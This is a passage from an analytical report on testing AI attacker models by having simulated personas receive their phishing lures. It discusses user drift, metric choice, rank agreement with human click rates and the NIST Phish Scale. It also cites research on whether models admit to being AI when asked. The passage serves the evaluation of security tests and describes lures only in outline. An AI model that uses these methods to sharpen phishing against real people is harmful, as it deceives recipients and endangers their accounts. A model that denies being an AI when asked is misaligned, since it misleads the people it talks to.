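The facts in Maria's persona should come from Maria, not from the attacker's research. If the attacker has confused her with another librarian, a persona built from that research will contain the same error, and the lure will look better than it is. The questionnaire Maria fills in therefore has to be broad enough to cover colleagues, projects and accounts before anyone knows which of them the attackers will mention.

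### Lures that turn into conversations

If the lure starts a chat, only the opening message can be the same for a person and their persona. Maria may reply by asking who is writing, while her persona may ask which link to use. The attacker model then answers different questions, and the two conversations diverge.

People can ask very different questions to find out whether they are talking to a human or an AI. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, showed 784 people from 49 countries the last turn of a conversation and asked what they would say next to find out which they were talking to. Only 31% of the 3,152 replies contained a direct question. In others, participants asked about the other party's life ("Are you married?") or proposed a test such as a video call, and 37% of replies contained no explicit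 probe. Some participants looked for confirmation in the context or dropped the conversation.

The researchers compared these replies with 100 machine-generated questions, 80 of them from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They turned each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the average distance between pairs. The average was 0.85 for the human questions and 0.53 for the machine-generated ones. Even among the questions from people who asked directly, it was 0.78.

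This affects the test of the attacker as well as the persona's realism. When the AISI researchers asked 17 text models the direct questions, the wording explained 26% of the variation in whether a model admitted to being an AI, and the choice of model explained 18%. Personas that all ask much the same thing may therefore never ask the question that would expose a particular attacker. But the machine-generated questions didn't come from 2,000 detailed profiles, and personas with more individual histories might do better.

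A tester can use the same opening, attacker instructions and maximum length for people and personas, then compare how whole conversations end. The tester can also replay a human conversation, stopping Maria's transcript just before one of her replies and having her persona write the next message. Both replies then follow the same conversation, so any difference between them comes from the persona. The replay can't show how the persona's own conversation would have ended.

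### When the lure changes the persona

Random assignment protects an experiment on people because the email a person receives doesn't change who that person is. Lin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that this doesn't hold for simulated users, because a short persona leaves most of the person unspecified and the model fills in the rest from other text it has processed, including the email being tested. The simulated person can therefore differ from one email to the next, which they call *user drift*.

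In terms of phishing, the simulated click rate for lure a is

click rate(a) = Σ P(click | x, a) × P(x | a)

where x stands for the kinds of person that would fit the persona text. In an experiment on people, the mix of kinds doesn't depend on the lure, so P(x | a) is just P(x). In a simulation it can change with every lure.

Suppose half of librarians are hurried and click on 16% of lures, and the other half are careful and click on 4%. Two equally good lures sent to these people will each have a 10% click rate. But if one lure is frantic and leads the model to play a hurried librarian three times out of four, its simulated click rate will be 0.75 × 16% + 0.25 × 4% = 13%. If the other is calm and leads the model to play a careful librarian three times out of four, its simulated rate will be 7%. The tester will then see a 6-point gap between two equally good attackers.

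Lin and colleagues looked for drift in two kinds of experiment, neither of them about phishing. In one, simulated users read a leading statement before answering an opinion poll. In the other, they discussed a book or film with an assistant that praised or criticized it. The researchers initially gave each user only an age and a sex. Afterwards they asked *negative control* questions, which cover things the treatment couldn't have changed, such as race or citizenship. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that no question could influence another.

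They measured drift as the total variation distance between the answers under the two conditions:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(z | A) − P(z | B)|

Here z ranges over the possible answers. If the answer to a question is "yes" in 70% of runs after lure A and 40% after lure B, the distance is 0.3. Chance alone keeps the distance above zero, so a tester should also calculate it for two batches of runs that received the same lure.

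Most of the models drifted. In the film experiment, the two smallest and oldest models hardly drifted. Lin and colleagues had expected this because weaker models infer less from context. If they are right, switching to a more capable model won't solve the problem.

To reduce the drift, they asked the simulated users for further facts, added those to the persona under both conditions, and measured again. General facts such as income and education sometimes increased the drift at first, while facts closely connected to the task usually reduced it. For OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B, the distance barely changed in the conversation experiments.

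Lin and colleagues had to add facts that the model had made up, but a matched phishing study has the advantage that the tester can use each participant's real answers. After a trial lure, the tester might ask each persona in a separate branch whether it has had phishing training and how its IT desk normally gets in touch. If the answers change between lures, the tester gives every persona its participant's real answers before the final test.

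### When the analyst changes the result

The tester must also choose a model, a prompt, the amount of personal detail, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The tester could easily defend any sensible combination afterwards. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tried many combinations on data from ordinary surveys.

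In one test, 85 people's scores on two psychological scales correlated at 0.26. Cummins simulated the same people with 252 combinations of model, settings, prompt format and demographic detail, and the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate combination gave 0.24. Raising only its temperature, from 1 to 1.5, changed the correlation to −0.18.

Cummins also repeated part of a well-known 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, which reported that a language model could reproduce the pattern of associations in American election survey data. Across 66 combinations, agreement with the human pattern ranged from r = 0.23 to r = 0.84, and 13 combinations produced too little usable output to score. Depending on the combination chosen, a researcher could have published either a favourable or a sceptical result from the same human data.

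A combination that did well by one measure often did badly by another, so testers who pick the prompt that best matches the overall click rate can't assume that it also ranks the lures correctly. Both of Cummins's tests used survey questions, and he cautions that simulations of behaviour may be sensitive to different choices, but that doesn't imply they are less sensitive.

Cummins recommends deciding in advance what the simulation is for and how to score it, then publishing the results for all reasonable combinations of settings, not only the best one. He also recommends choosing a combination on one part of the human data and testing it on another. In the phishing example, the tester could try combinations of three models, three prompts and two temperatures on six of the scenarios, and keep the other four for the final test. The tester should split the data by scenario, because four lures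 about the same broken calendar are too alike for some to test a choice made on the others.

Holding scenarios back leaves each attacker with 800 human responses in the final test, which raises the standard error of its click rate from 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points. Cummins's own trial of the method shows why sample size matters. On one half of the 85 people, the best combination gave a correlation of 0.169 against the human 0.165, but on the other half it gave −0.02 against 0.357. With the 500 people in the election data, the best combination scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second.

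## Do personas click and disclose as often as people?

Without a matched phishing study, the evidence on the gap between simulated and human click rates comes from research on privacy decisions, persuasion and customer service. Simulated people in that research are sometimes more compliant than real people and sometimes more careful, so a tester can't assume that simulated click rates are always too high or always too low.

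### Measuring the error

Let s be the simulated click rate for a lure and h the human one. The *signed error* is the average of s − h over all the lures, and it is positive when personas click too often. The *mean absolute error* is the average of |s − h|, which ignores the direction of each gap. A third method fits a straight line that predicts the human rates from the simulated ones:

h = a + b × s

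In a perfect simulation, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. The invented figures below show why a tester needs all of these measures.

| Who receives the lures | Lure A | Lure B | Lure C | Lure D | Signed error | Mean absolute error | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% | – | – | – |
| "Offset" personas | 24% | 28% | 32% | 36% | +20 | 20 | h = s − 20 |
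| "Tripling" personas | 12% | 24% | 36% | 48% | +20 | 20 | h = s / 3 |
| "Stretching" personas | 1% | 7% | 13% | 19% | 0 | 2 | h = 3.3 + 0.67s |

The offset and tripling personas have the same signed error and mean absolute error, but they imply different human click rates. Suppose 60% of personas click on a fifth lure. The human rate should be about 40% if the personas are always 20 points too high, but about 20% if they triple every rate. Similarly, a 6-point gap between two lures among personas corresponds to a 6-point gap among people if the personas are offset, but only a 2-point gap if they triple every rate.

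Simulated rates can't exceed human rates by a constant 20 points at every level, because a simulated rate of 15% would then correspond to a human rate of −5%. Since most real click rates are low, an error that grows with the rate is more plausible than a constant offset.

The stretching personas click too rarely on weak lures and too often on strong ones. These errors cancel out, so the signed error is zero, and a tester who compared only average click rates would miss them.

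Some error comes from sampling noise in the human data. With 200 people per lure and a click rate of 10%, even a simulation that predicted the true rates exactly would have a mean absolute error of about 1.7 points. The best agreement a simulation can reach given this noise is called the *human ceiling*.

Click and disclosure rates need separate calculations because personas can match people on one but not the other. If personas matched the 11.5% click rate at Bethany and colleagues' university, but every persona that clicked also typed a password, their disclosure rate would be 11.5%, more than twice the human rate of 5.1%.

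### What a security benchmark's scores measure

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SP-ABCBench, the broadest test of simulated security behaviour so far. It consists of 30 tests based on 15 published studies of people. Four tests cover attitudes, 11 cover behaviour, and 15 check relations between answers, such as whether people with stronger security attitudes also report safer habits. In the behaviour tests, a simulated participant might decide whether to admit in a survey that they have shoplifted, or whether to give real details on a sign-up page, but no test involves a phishing email or a stolen password.

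Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. It's tempting to read 64 as "about two-thirds right", but the behaviour scores don't measure closeness to a human rate. Most behaviour tests compare two versions of a situation, for example a sign-up page with and without a link to a privacy policy. The ratio r is the simulated rate in the version that should produce more of the behaviour, divided by the rate in the other version. If r is between 0 and 1, the score is 50 × r. If r is above 1, the score is

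score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100)

and any ratio above 100 counts as 100.

This formula rewards only a large effect in the right direction, and the human ratio doesn't appear in it. Suppose 70% of people answer an embarrassing question honestly on a casual-looking quiz and 50% do so on a formal one, a ratio of 1.4. A simulation that reproduced both figures would score 54, slightly more than the 50 it would get if the page's design made no difference. To score 95, it would need a ratio of about 63, for instance 63% on the casual quiz and 1% on the formal one. The paper's appendix nevertheless describes several of these tests as rewarding closeness to the published ratio.

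The base rate also limits the score. If half of the simulated participants disclose in one version, the ratio can't exceed 2 even if all of them disclose in the other, so the score can't exceed 57.5.

Li and colleagues report scores above 95 on some behaviour tests. Under their formula, scores this high mean that simulated participants reacted very strongly in the expected direction, perhaps much more strongly than people do. In the sign-up test, all 100 personas in one group gave fake details when the page had no privacy policy, but only 21 did when it had one. Disclosure of real details therefore rose from 0% to 79%, which would earn a perfect score whatever the human figures were.

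One behaviour test may have its ratio inverted. In the original experiment, people disclosed more when they had explicit control over what would be published. The appendix divides the low-control rate by the high-control rate, so a simulation that behaved like people would score below 50. Li and colleagues cite reversed results on this test as a reason for caution about simulated users, but the ratio's definition might explain some of those results.

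The attitude scores are a better measure of absolute agreement, because they compare average questionnaire answers with the published human averages. The score is 100 × (1 − |d|/2), where d is the gap between the averages in standard deviations. The mean attitude score of 66 means a gap of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which is large enough to matter in most surveys. But these scores are only indirect evidence about clicking, because the questionnaire covers security habits.

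### Simulated staff who fall for everything or nothing

Miao and colleagues simulated phishing, but without human recipients for comparison. Their results still show how widely simulated responses vary. The table below gives the miss rate, the share of phishing emails that the simulated employees failed to catch, for each type of attack. The attacker wrote to random colleagues, either with or without access to earlier emails.

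| Type of attack | Without earlier emails | With earlier emails |
|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 0% | 0% |
| Authority impersonation | 15% | 45% |
| Business email compromise | 25% | 35% |
| Malware | 55% | 53% |
| Information gathering | 50% | 100% |
| Social engineering | – | 100% |

Each column covers about 100 emails, so some types have very few. The attacker with access to earlier emails sent about 20 credential-theft emails, 12 information-gathering emails and 9 social-engineering emails. The small samples still don't explain the spread in miss rates. If the emails were independent, no misses in 20 would be unlikely with a true miss rate above about 16%, and 12 misses in 12 would be unlikely with a rate below about 76%.

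A miss may not be a click, however. Miao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the recipient clicks a link or opens an attachment, but their simulated employees raised a false alarm on only 4% of ordinary emails. Either the employees clicked or opened something in the other 96%, which is hard to believe, or an email they ignored counts as a miss. If ignored emails count as misses, the true click rates are lower than the figures in the table, and the 100% figures could include emails that nobody acted on.

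The 0% for credential theft doesn't have this problem, but it looks too low for people, since about 11% of recipients in Bethany and colleagues' experiment entered data after the supervisor's request. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the simulated employees had far more warning. Their instructions said the sender's account might be compromised and that clicking a link in a phishing email would leak the owner's information. Bethany and colleagues' participants saw no such warning when they opened their mail.

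The settings may also have pushed the rates towards the extremes. Every simulated employee ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, at a temperature of 0, the least random setting, so most similar personas will react alike to similar emails. Real staff differ in mood, workload and attention, and the same lure rarely fools all of them.

### Persuasion that works better on personas

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) directly compares how people and simulated participants respond to attempts to promote environmentally friendly behaviour. The analysis covered 1,129 American adults, 1,129 simulated participants built from those adults' profiles, and 1,200 personas invented by a program. (The abstract gives a total of 3,200, but the groups add up to about 3,450.) Some participants read a fixed message, and others chatted with a language model for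 up to five rounds. All answered the same questions before and after.

The people barely moved, while the personas moved a lot. These are some of the changes, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | People | Personas from real profiles | Invented personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Intention to act | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
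| Reported use of single-use plastic | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

The strangest result is in the last row, where the personas' reports of how much plastic they had already used shifted to fit the message. The human answers stayed the same, as they should, since a short chat can change people's plans but not their past use. The shift in the personas' answers resembles the user drift that Lin and colleagues measured.

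The personas' average intention score was also too high before the intervention, at about 77, compared with about 71 for the people whose profiles they were built from. Personas in a phishing test could err in the same two ways, by clicking too often on every lure or by responding too strongly to whatever makes one lure more persuasive than another.

Doudkin and colleagues call the gap a "synthetic persuasion paradox". It's strong evidence that personas can overreact to a persuasive message, but they may not overreact to phishing in the same way. Agreeing with a climate message is socially approved and has no downside for a persona, while handing over a password is neither approved nor in the recipient's interest.

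### Customers who make the task too easy, or too hard

Two teams replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a test of AI customer-service agents, with real people. The agent tries to complete a task such as returning an order or changing a flight. Its success depends partly on what the customer says, much as an attacker model's success depends on its target, but the customer wants the agent to succeed.

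In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language-model simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations, a signed error of 14 points.

The transcripts suggest why. When an agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only those. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and thanked the agent. Across all conversations, 29% of the human messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Human customers also accused the agent more often, while the simulators tended to suggest something else to try. Zhou and colleagues describe dealing with simulated customers as an "easy mode" for the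 agent.

They measured the error in success rates by sorting the tasks into five levels of difficulty, taking the absolute gap between human and simulated success at each level, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on levels with more tasks. This *expected calibration error* is a mean absolute error over levels, not single tasks, so it can miss errors that cancel within a level. For example, if simulated success is 20 points too high on one task and 20 points too low on another at the same level, those two errors add nothing to the gap.

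For the 12 general-purpose models in the main results, this error ranged from 9.6 to 17.2 points. Zhou and colleagues also had three separate groups of people do every task, and those groups differed from each other by 8.1 points on the same measure. The best simulator, GPT-4o, was therefore only slightly further from people than people were from each other. But the team kept only the human conversations in which a judge model rated the participant as having followed the role properly. If this filter removed some of the most uncooperative participants, the real gap is wider.

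*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that simulated customers can succeed more or less often than people, depending on the task. The team ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose three tasks at each success rate, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20, and gave those 18 tasks to people. American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where the simulated customers never had, but only 39.0% of the time on those where the simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time.

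Most of this error does not show up in the average. The team chose equal numbers of tasks at each level, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design. The human rate was 45.2%, which gives a signed error of about 5 points, but the expected calibration error was 15.1.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the team selected them. If a simulated rate of 0% is wrong, it must be too low. A simulated customer who succeeds at a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the tasks may have scored 0% by chance. Running the simulation again on the chosen tasks would show how much of the gap is real. Chance is a weaker explanation for the error on the 60% tasks. GPT-4o averaged 68% over all the retail tasks, so a second run of the 60% tasks would be more likely to come out higher than to fall to 39%.

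The error also depended on which group the simulation was meant to represent. The human success rate was 50.6% among White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% among Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated rate of 50% was therefore almost exactly right on average for the first group but nearly 11 points too high for the second. Even for the first group, the expected calibration error was 11.7 points.

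### Too careful or too compliant?

Personas probably click less often than people. Language models can be good at detecting phishing. Heiding and colleagues reported a detection rate of 97.25% on a set of 381 emails. A model that recognises a phishing email may be bad at simulating someone who doesn't. Li and colleagues found that simulated participants applied security rules regardless of the situation. In the sign-up test, personas whose descriptions mentioned their attitude to security and privacy gave fake details at least 99 times out of 100, whether or not the page had a privacy policy.

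But Miao and colleagues' simulated employees, who had an explicit warning, missed half or more of the malware, though they caught every credential-theft email. If recognition controlled the personas' behaviour, they would have missed hardly any phishing. Squire's buyers also paid a scammer in most conversations unless they were given a guarded persona. Giving a model the same lures twice, once to classify and once to answer in character, would test the explanation directly. If recognition causes the caution, the persona should click mainly on lures that the model fails to classify as phishing.

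Models' training to be helpful might instead make a persona do whatever an email asks. The polite simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' study fit this account, as do Doudkin and colleagues' easily persuaded personas. The hardest tasks in Seshadri and colleagues' study don't fit it, because the agent succeeded less often with simulated customers than with people, and more cooperative customers should have made it succeed more often. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent also succeeded less often than it did with people when the customer was one of the four simulators that developers had specially trained to imitate users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to weak instruction-following, not realism, so a simulated customer can evidently make an agent fail for reasons other than caution.

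Models may tend to give the answer that a responsible person is supposed to give, such as supporting climate policy, using less plastic or refusing to give real details to an unknown website. This tendency might explain some of the caution and some of the compliance. If so, personas would resist a lure that is recognisably phishing but comply with one that looks like an ordinary duty, such as answering a colleague's question. Miao and colleagues' results fit that pattern, with no misses for credential theft and many for information gathering. The tendency doesn't explain Squire's buyers, although their personas may have outweighed it.

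Either kind of error would be larger if personas responded uniformly. In one of Li and colleagues' questionnaires, 754 of 759 personas in one group chose the highest answer when asked whether they shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. If nearly every persona reads a lure in the same way, a slight lean towards caution or compliance moves the click rate close to 0% or 100%. Human click rates would vary less from lure to lure, so the slope of the fitted line would be well below 1.

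None of this evidence can predict whether personas will respond too often or too rarely to a particular lure. The most useful prediction for a phishing study is that personas will click too rarely on obvious lures and too often on lures that look like routine work, the same pattern the stretching personas showed. Testers comparing people with personas therefore have a reason to include both kinds of lure.

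### Did better personas or prompts help?

In Doudkin and colleagues' experiment, personas built from participants' real profiles overshot the human change in policy support and intentions by roughly half as much as invented personas did. But they did worse than invented personas on reported plastic use, and both kinds of persona still overshot by much more than the human change itself.

Li and colleagues tested four kinds of persona. Their attitude score, unlike their behaviour score, uses human averages. On attitudes, descriptions that included a person's general approach to security and privacy did best, scoring 72, which is equivalent to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations from people. Descriptions written around the particular test scored only 54, a gap of about 0.9. They did best on behaviour, but the behaviour score is higher for stronger reactions, and a persona written for the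 test is likely to react strongly. This is another reason to finish phishing personas before anyone sees the lures.

They also tried a prompt that asked the model to act like a typical person who makes quick judgements and weighs privacy against convenience. It raised behaviour scores by about 3 points on average. But on one question about shoplifting, the share of simulated participants who declined to admit it rose from 79% to 90%, even though many more of them mentioned benefits in their reasons. Without the human rate for the same question, the higher score doesn't show that their decisions became more realistic.

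Zhou and colleagues ran the clearest test of a prompt, because they could compare the result with human behavior. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors, as their human customers had. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and emotional messages became rarer instead of more common. The expected calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points.

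Switching to a more capable model isn't a more reliable fix. Zhou and colleagues found that general ability didn't reliably make a simulator more faithful, and in Li and colleagues' tests GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61, while the larger GPT-4.1 scored 50. Both teams used models older than today's best, so the size of the errors may have changed. Changing the model can also change the result. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed only the model simulating the customer, success rates ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A tester who changes the model or rewrites the prompt therefore has to compare the personas' click rate with people's again, even if the new personas sound more human.

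## Do the same lures work best on people and on personas?

A tester can pick out the most dangerous of ten emails by knowing how they rank, without knowing their exact click rates. Most of the evidence on whether personas and people produce the same ranking comes from human phishing experiments and from studies that compare people with models on persuasion and interface design.

### Scoring an order

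Testers have two common measures of rank agreement. Both run from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). *Spearman's rank correlation* depends on how far each lure moves. If d is the difference between a lure's rank among people and its rank among personas, and n is the number of lures, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

*Kendall's rank correlation* depends on pairs of lures. If C pairs have the same order in both sets of results and D pairs have opposite orders, then

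τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The figures below are invented.

| Who receives the lures | Lure A | Lure B | Lure C | Lure D | Lure E | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4% | 6% | 9% | 12% | 18% | – | – |
| "Swapping" personas | 10% | 8% | 35% | 30% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "Leaping" personas | 30% | 10% | 20% | 45% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| "All-or-nothing" personas | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.77 |

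The swapping personas put A above B and C above D. Four lures are each off by one rank, so the squared rank differences sum to 4 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Eight of the ten pairs are in the right order and two are wrong, so Kendall's tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

The leaping personas also get two pairs wrong, because lure A moves past both B and C, so Kendall's correlation is still 0.6. Spearman's falls to 0.7 because A is two ranks out, and Spearman's squares the rank differences, which makes one large move count for more than several small ones. Kendall's is easier to explain, since without ties a value of 0.6 always means that 80% of the pairs are in the right order. With only two items, as in the behaviour tests of SP-ABCBench, the order is either right or wrong.

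### When most simulated rates are 0% or 100%

The all-or-nothing personas are plausible. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 repeat 12 user-interface studies in which 3,431 people had chosen where to click first on a screen. When they simulated participants one at a time, each with a detailed persona, the personas together chose an average of 1.16 different elements per task, compared with nine for people. If personas are that uniform about phishing, either all of them will click on a lure or none will.

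Lures with equal rates share the average of the ranks they would have filled. Among the all-or-nothing personas, A, B and C each get rank 2, while D and E each get 4.5. The short formula for Spearman's correlation is exact only without ties, so the tester calculates an ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, which here gives 0.87. Kendall's needs a corrected version, called tau-b:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂))

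P is the total number of pairs, T₁ is the number tied among people, and T₂ is the number tied among personas. Four of the ten pairs are tied among the personas and the other six are in the right order, so τ_b = 6/√(10 × 6) = 0.77.

These personas do better than the swapping personas on both measures, even though they don't distinguish a 4% lure from a 9% one. If the tester needs a complete order, it's fairer to divide by all ten pairs, which lowers Kendall's correlation to 0.6, and to report the number of ties next to it. If no persona clicks on anything, there is no order to score, and both formulas divide zero by zero.

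Extra runs won't break the ties if each persona does the same thing every time, but a more finely graded outcome might. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked models whether an argument changed their view and why, then had another model score each explanation from 0 to 100 for the amount of change. The scores ranked the explanations in nearly the same order as human readers did (Kendall correlation 0.89). This shows that a model can score explanations much as people do, but a finer scale won't help if the explanations are unlike human reactions.

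Kuric and colleagues report a "rank-order agreement" of 0.16 for a version in which GPT-4.1 estimated the clicks of a whole group at once. This is the share of options with exactly the same rank in both lists, not a rank correlation. If a simulation swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on in a list of ten, no option would keep its rank, so the share would be 0, but Spearman's correlation would be 0.94.

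### The human ceiling for lure order

Noise in the human click rates limits rank agreement too. The ceiling depends on the *reliability* of the human rates, which is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between lures:

reliability = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance of noise)

Suppose 200 people receive each lure and the true click rates mostly lie between 5% and 15%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Sampling noise then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so the reliability is 2.6² / (2.6² + 2.1²), or about 0.6.

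The highest correlation to expect is

ceiling = √(human reliability × simulated reliability)

A simulator with no noise of its own has a reliability of 1, so the ceiling is √0.6 ≈ 0.77. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and roughly right for Spearman's. With 50 people per lure the ceiling drops to about 0.52, and with 800 it rises to 0.93. It also drops when the lures' true rates are closer together. If their standard deviation were only 1 point, 200 people per lure would give a ceiling of about 0.43.

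A second group of 200 people per lure would predict the first group's rates less well than a perfect simulator would, because both sets of human rates would be noisy. The two groups' rates would correlate at only about 0.6, so a simulation that reaches 0.6 predicts how the lures rank with people as well as repeating the human experiment would.

Testers never see the true click rates, but they can estimate the reliability of the measured ones by splitting the people at random into two halves and correlating the lures' click rates between the halves. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the full sample is about 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.43 gives a reliability of about 0.6.

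### Ten lures are very few

Testing each lure on more people reduces the noise, but large human experiments often test few lures. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied over 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation for eight months with only ten phishing campaigns.

Statisticians usually estimate the uncertainty in a correlation r by converting it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For Spearman's correlation, the standard error of z is about √(1.06/(n − 3)), where n is the number of lures. With ten lures, an observed correlation of 0.7 gives z = 0.87 with a 95% margin of ±0.76, which converts back to a correlation between 0.10 and 0.93. The simulator might therefore be excellent or nearly useless, and another simulator that scored 0.5 on the same lures might be better.

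Forty independent lures would narrow the range to about 0.5 to 0.8. If four attackers each write one lure for the same ten scenarios, the real uncertainty is greater, because lures that share a scenario, such as the four emails about Maria's calendar, will tend to do well or badly together.

### Can a simulator beat a person with a checklist?

A positive correlation between how well lures work on people and on personas isn't much of an achievement if someone could get the same ranking by reading the emails. The obvious method to compare against is the Phish Scale, a rating method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) introduced it to help organisations explain why click rates vary between training exercises, and NIST published a user guide in 2023.

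The rater counts the cues in the email, such as spelling mistakes, an odd sender address or a threat. One to eight cues count as few, nine to 14 as some, and 15 or more as many. The rater then judges whether the premise's fit with the recipients' work is high, medium or low, and uses a table to look up the email's difficulty, meaning how hard it is to recognise as phishing. For example, an email with few cues and a high fit is very difficult, and one with many cues and a low fit is least difficult.

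Steves and colleagues applied the scale to seven emails that NIST had sent to its own staff.

| Email | Cues | Fit with work | Rated difficulty | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety notice from the director's "personal" Gmail | 7 | High | Very | 49.3% |
| Warning about visits to restricted websites | 14 | High | Very | 43.8% |
| Unpaid invoice | 8 | High | Very | 20.5% |
| New voicemail | 11 | Medium | Moderate | 11.6% |
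| Valentine's e-card | 13 | Low | Moderate to least | 11.0% |
| Order confirmation | 18 | Medium | Moderate | 9.1% |
| Security token check | 12 | Medium | Moderate | 8.7% |

With the e-card ranked last for difficulty, the ratings and click rates have a Spearman correlation of 0.77 and a tau-b of 0.62. The click counts for the top two emails appear to be swapped, but the difficulty scale rates those emails equally, so correcting the swap would change neither figure. Ranking the emails by their fit with work alone gives the same order. Ranking them by number of cues alone gives a Spearman correlation of only 0.5, or 0.32 if the top two click counts are in fact swapped.

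This test is biased toward a good result because Steves and colleagues used the same click rates to help set the boundary between "few" and "some" cues. Five of the emails went to a single department, with about 70 recipients each, and the other two went to about 5,000 staff, so the audience varied along with the email. With only seven emails, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value close to zero.

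Rozema and Davis ran a much larger test in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Each employee received one of 19 phishing emails, which the company's security staff had rated for difficulty using the Phish Scale as a guide. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard.

The difference was far too large to be chance, with F = 41.4. The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them, and is around 1 when the groups don't really differ. But difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variation in whether an individual clicked. (The published rates and group sizes imply about 1.5%, perhaps because the rates average the training groups without weighting them by size. Either share is tiny.)

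These results don't conflict, because F grows with the number of people even when the share of variation explained stays the same. With the same effect and 600 employees, F would have been about 2, which chance could easily produce. The share is small because 85% of the people who got a hard email still didn't click, and the email's difficulty doesn't predict which 15% would.

Suppose two lures have true click rates of 5% and 15%, and each is sent to half the staff. Knowing both rates exactly would let a tester rank the lures correctly, but would explain only 0.05² / (0.1 × 0.9), or 2.8%, of the variation in clicking between individuals. An effect that looks negligible in a model of individuals can therefore be enough to rank lures.

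It's less clear that the scale itself explains the result. Rozema and Davis's appendix lists emails with 16 cues and the top fit score under all three labels (easy, medium and hard). It also labels a vague warning about software vulnerabilities as hard, although that email has 18 cues and a low fit, which would make it least difficult under the 2019 table. Something other than the two scores must have influenced the labels. The result is better evidence that experienced security staff can judge an email's difficulty than that the formula can predict it.

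That still sets a reasonable baseline. Before any results are in, two or three people who know the recipients' workplace can rate every lure in an afternoon. If the personas' ranking of the lures doesn't match human clicks better than those ratings do, the simulation hasn't improved the ranking.

The ratings should be easiest to outperform among lures for the same scenario. Four emails about the same calendar fit Maria's job equally well, and fluent attacker models make few spelling mistakes, so the scale will often give them the same rating. Rozema and Davis question whether the scale will stay relevant now that AI-written phishing lacks the traditional flaws. Judging fit may remain more useful than counting cues, since all of the scale's predictive power in the 2019 data came from fit.

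### Models respond to different cues

Personas will rank lures in the wrong order if they respond to different features of a message than people do. Chen and colleagues tested this on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments, and mark any reply that changes their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models then played the poster and judged each reply separately.

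The models were right 54–59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. They agreed more with each other, with kappas of 0.19 to 0.55. If three different models put the lures in the same order, a tester therefore can't treat that as confirmation that people would too.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the replies by whether they appealed to reason, emotion or credibility (such as expertise or personal experience). Half the replies in the sample were successful by design, so only comparisons between rows and columns matter.

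| Appeals in the reply | Changed the person's mind | Changed the models' minds (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, emotion and credibility | 57.1% | 65.9% |
| Emotion and credibility | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| Emotion only | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Credibility only | 30.8% | 29.7% |

Emotion alone did better than credibility alone among people but worse among models. Adding credibility to an emotional reply made almost no difference to its success with people but doubled its success with models. Much of this is based on small samples, since only about 60 replies (1%) relied on emotion alone and about a dozen on credibility alone. The top row is more reliable, with about 900 replies.

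Style also affected people and models differently. People were more likely to be persuaded by replies that introduced new material, and models by replies that stayed close to the original post. Confident wording made replies more persuasive to people but had no effect on models. Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both.

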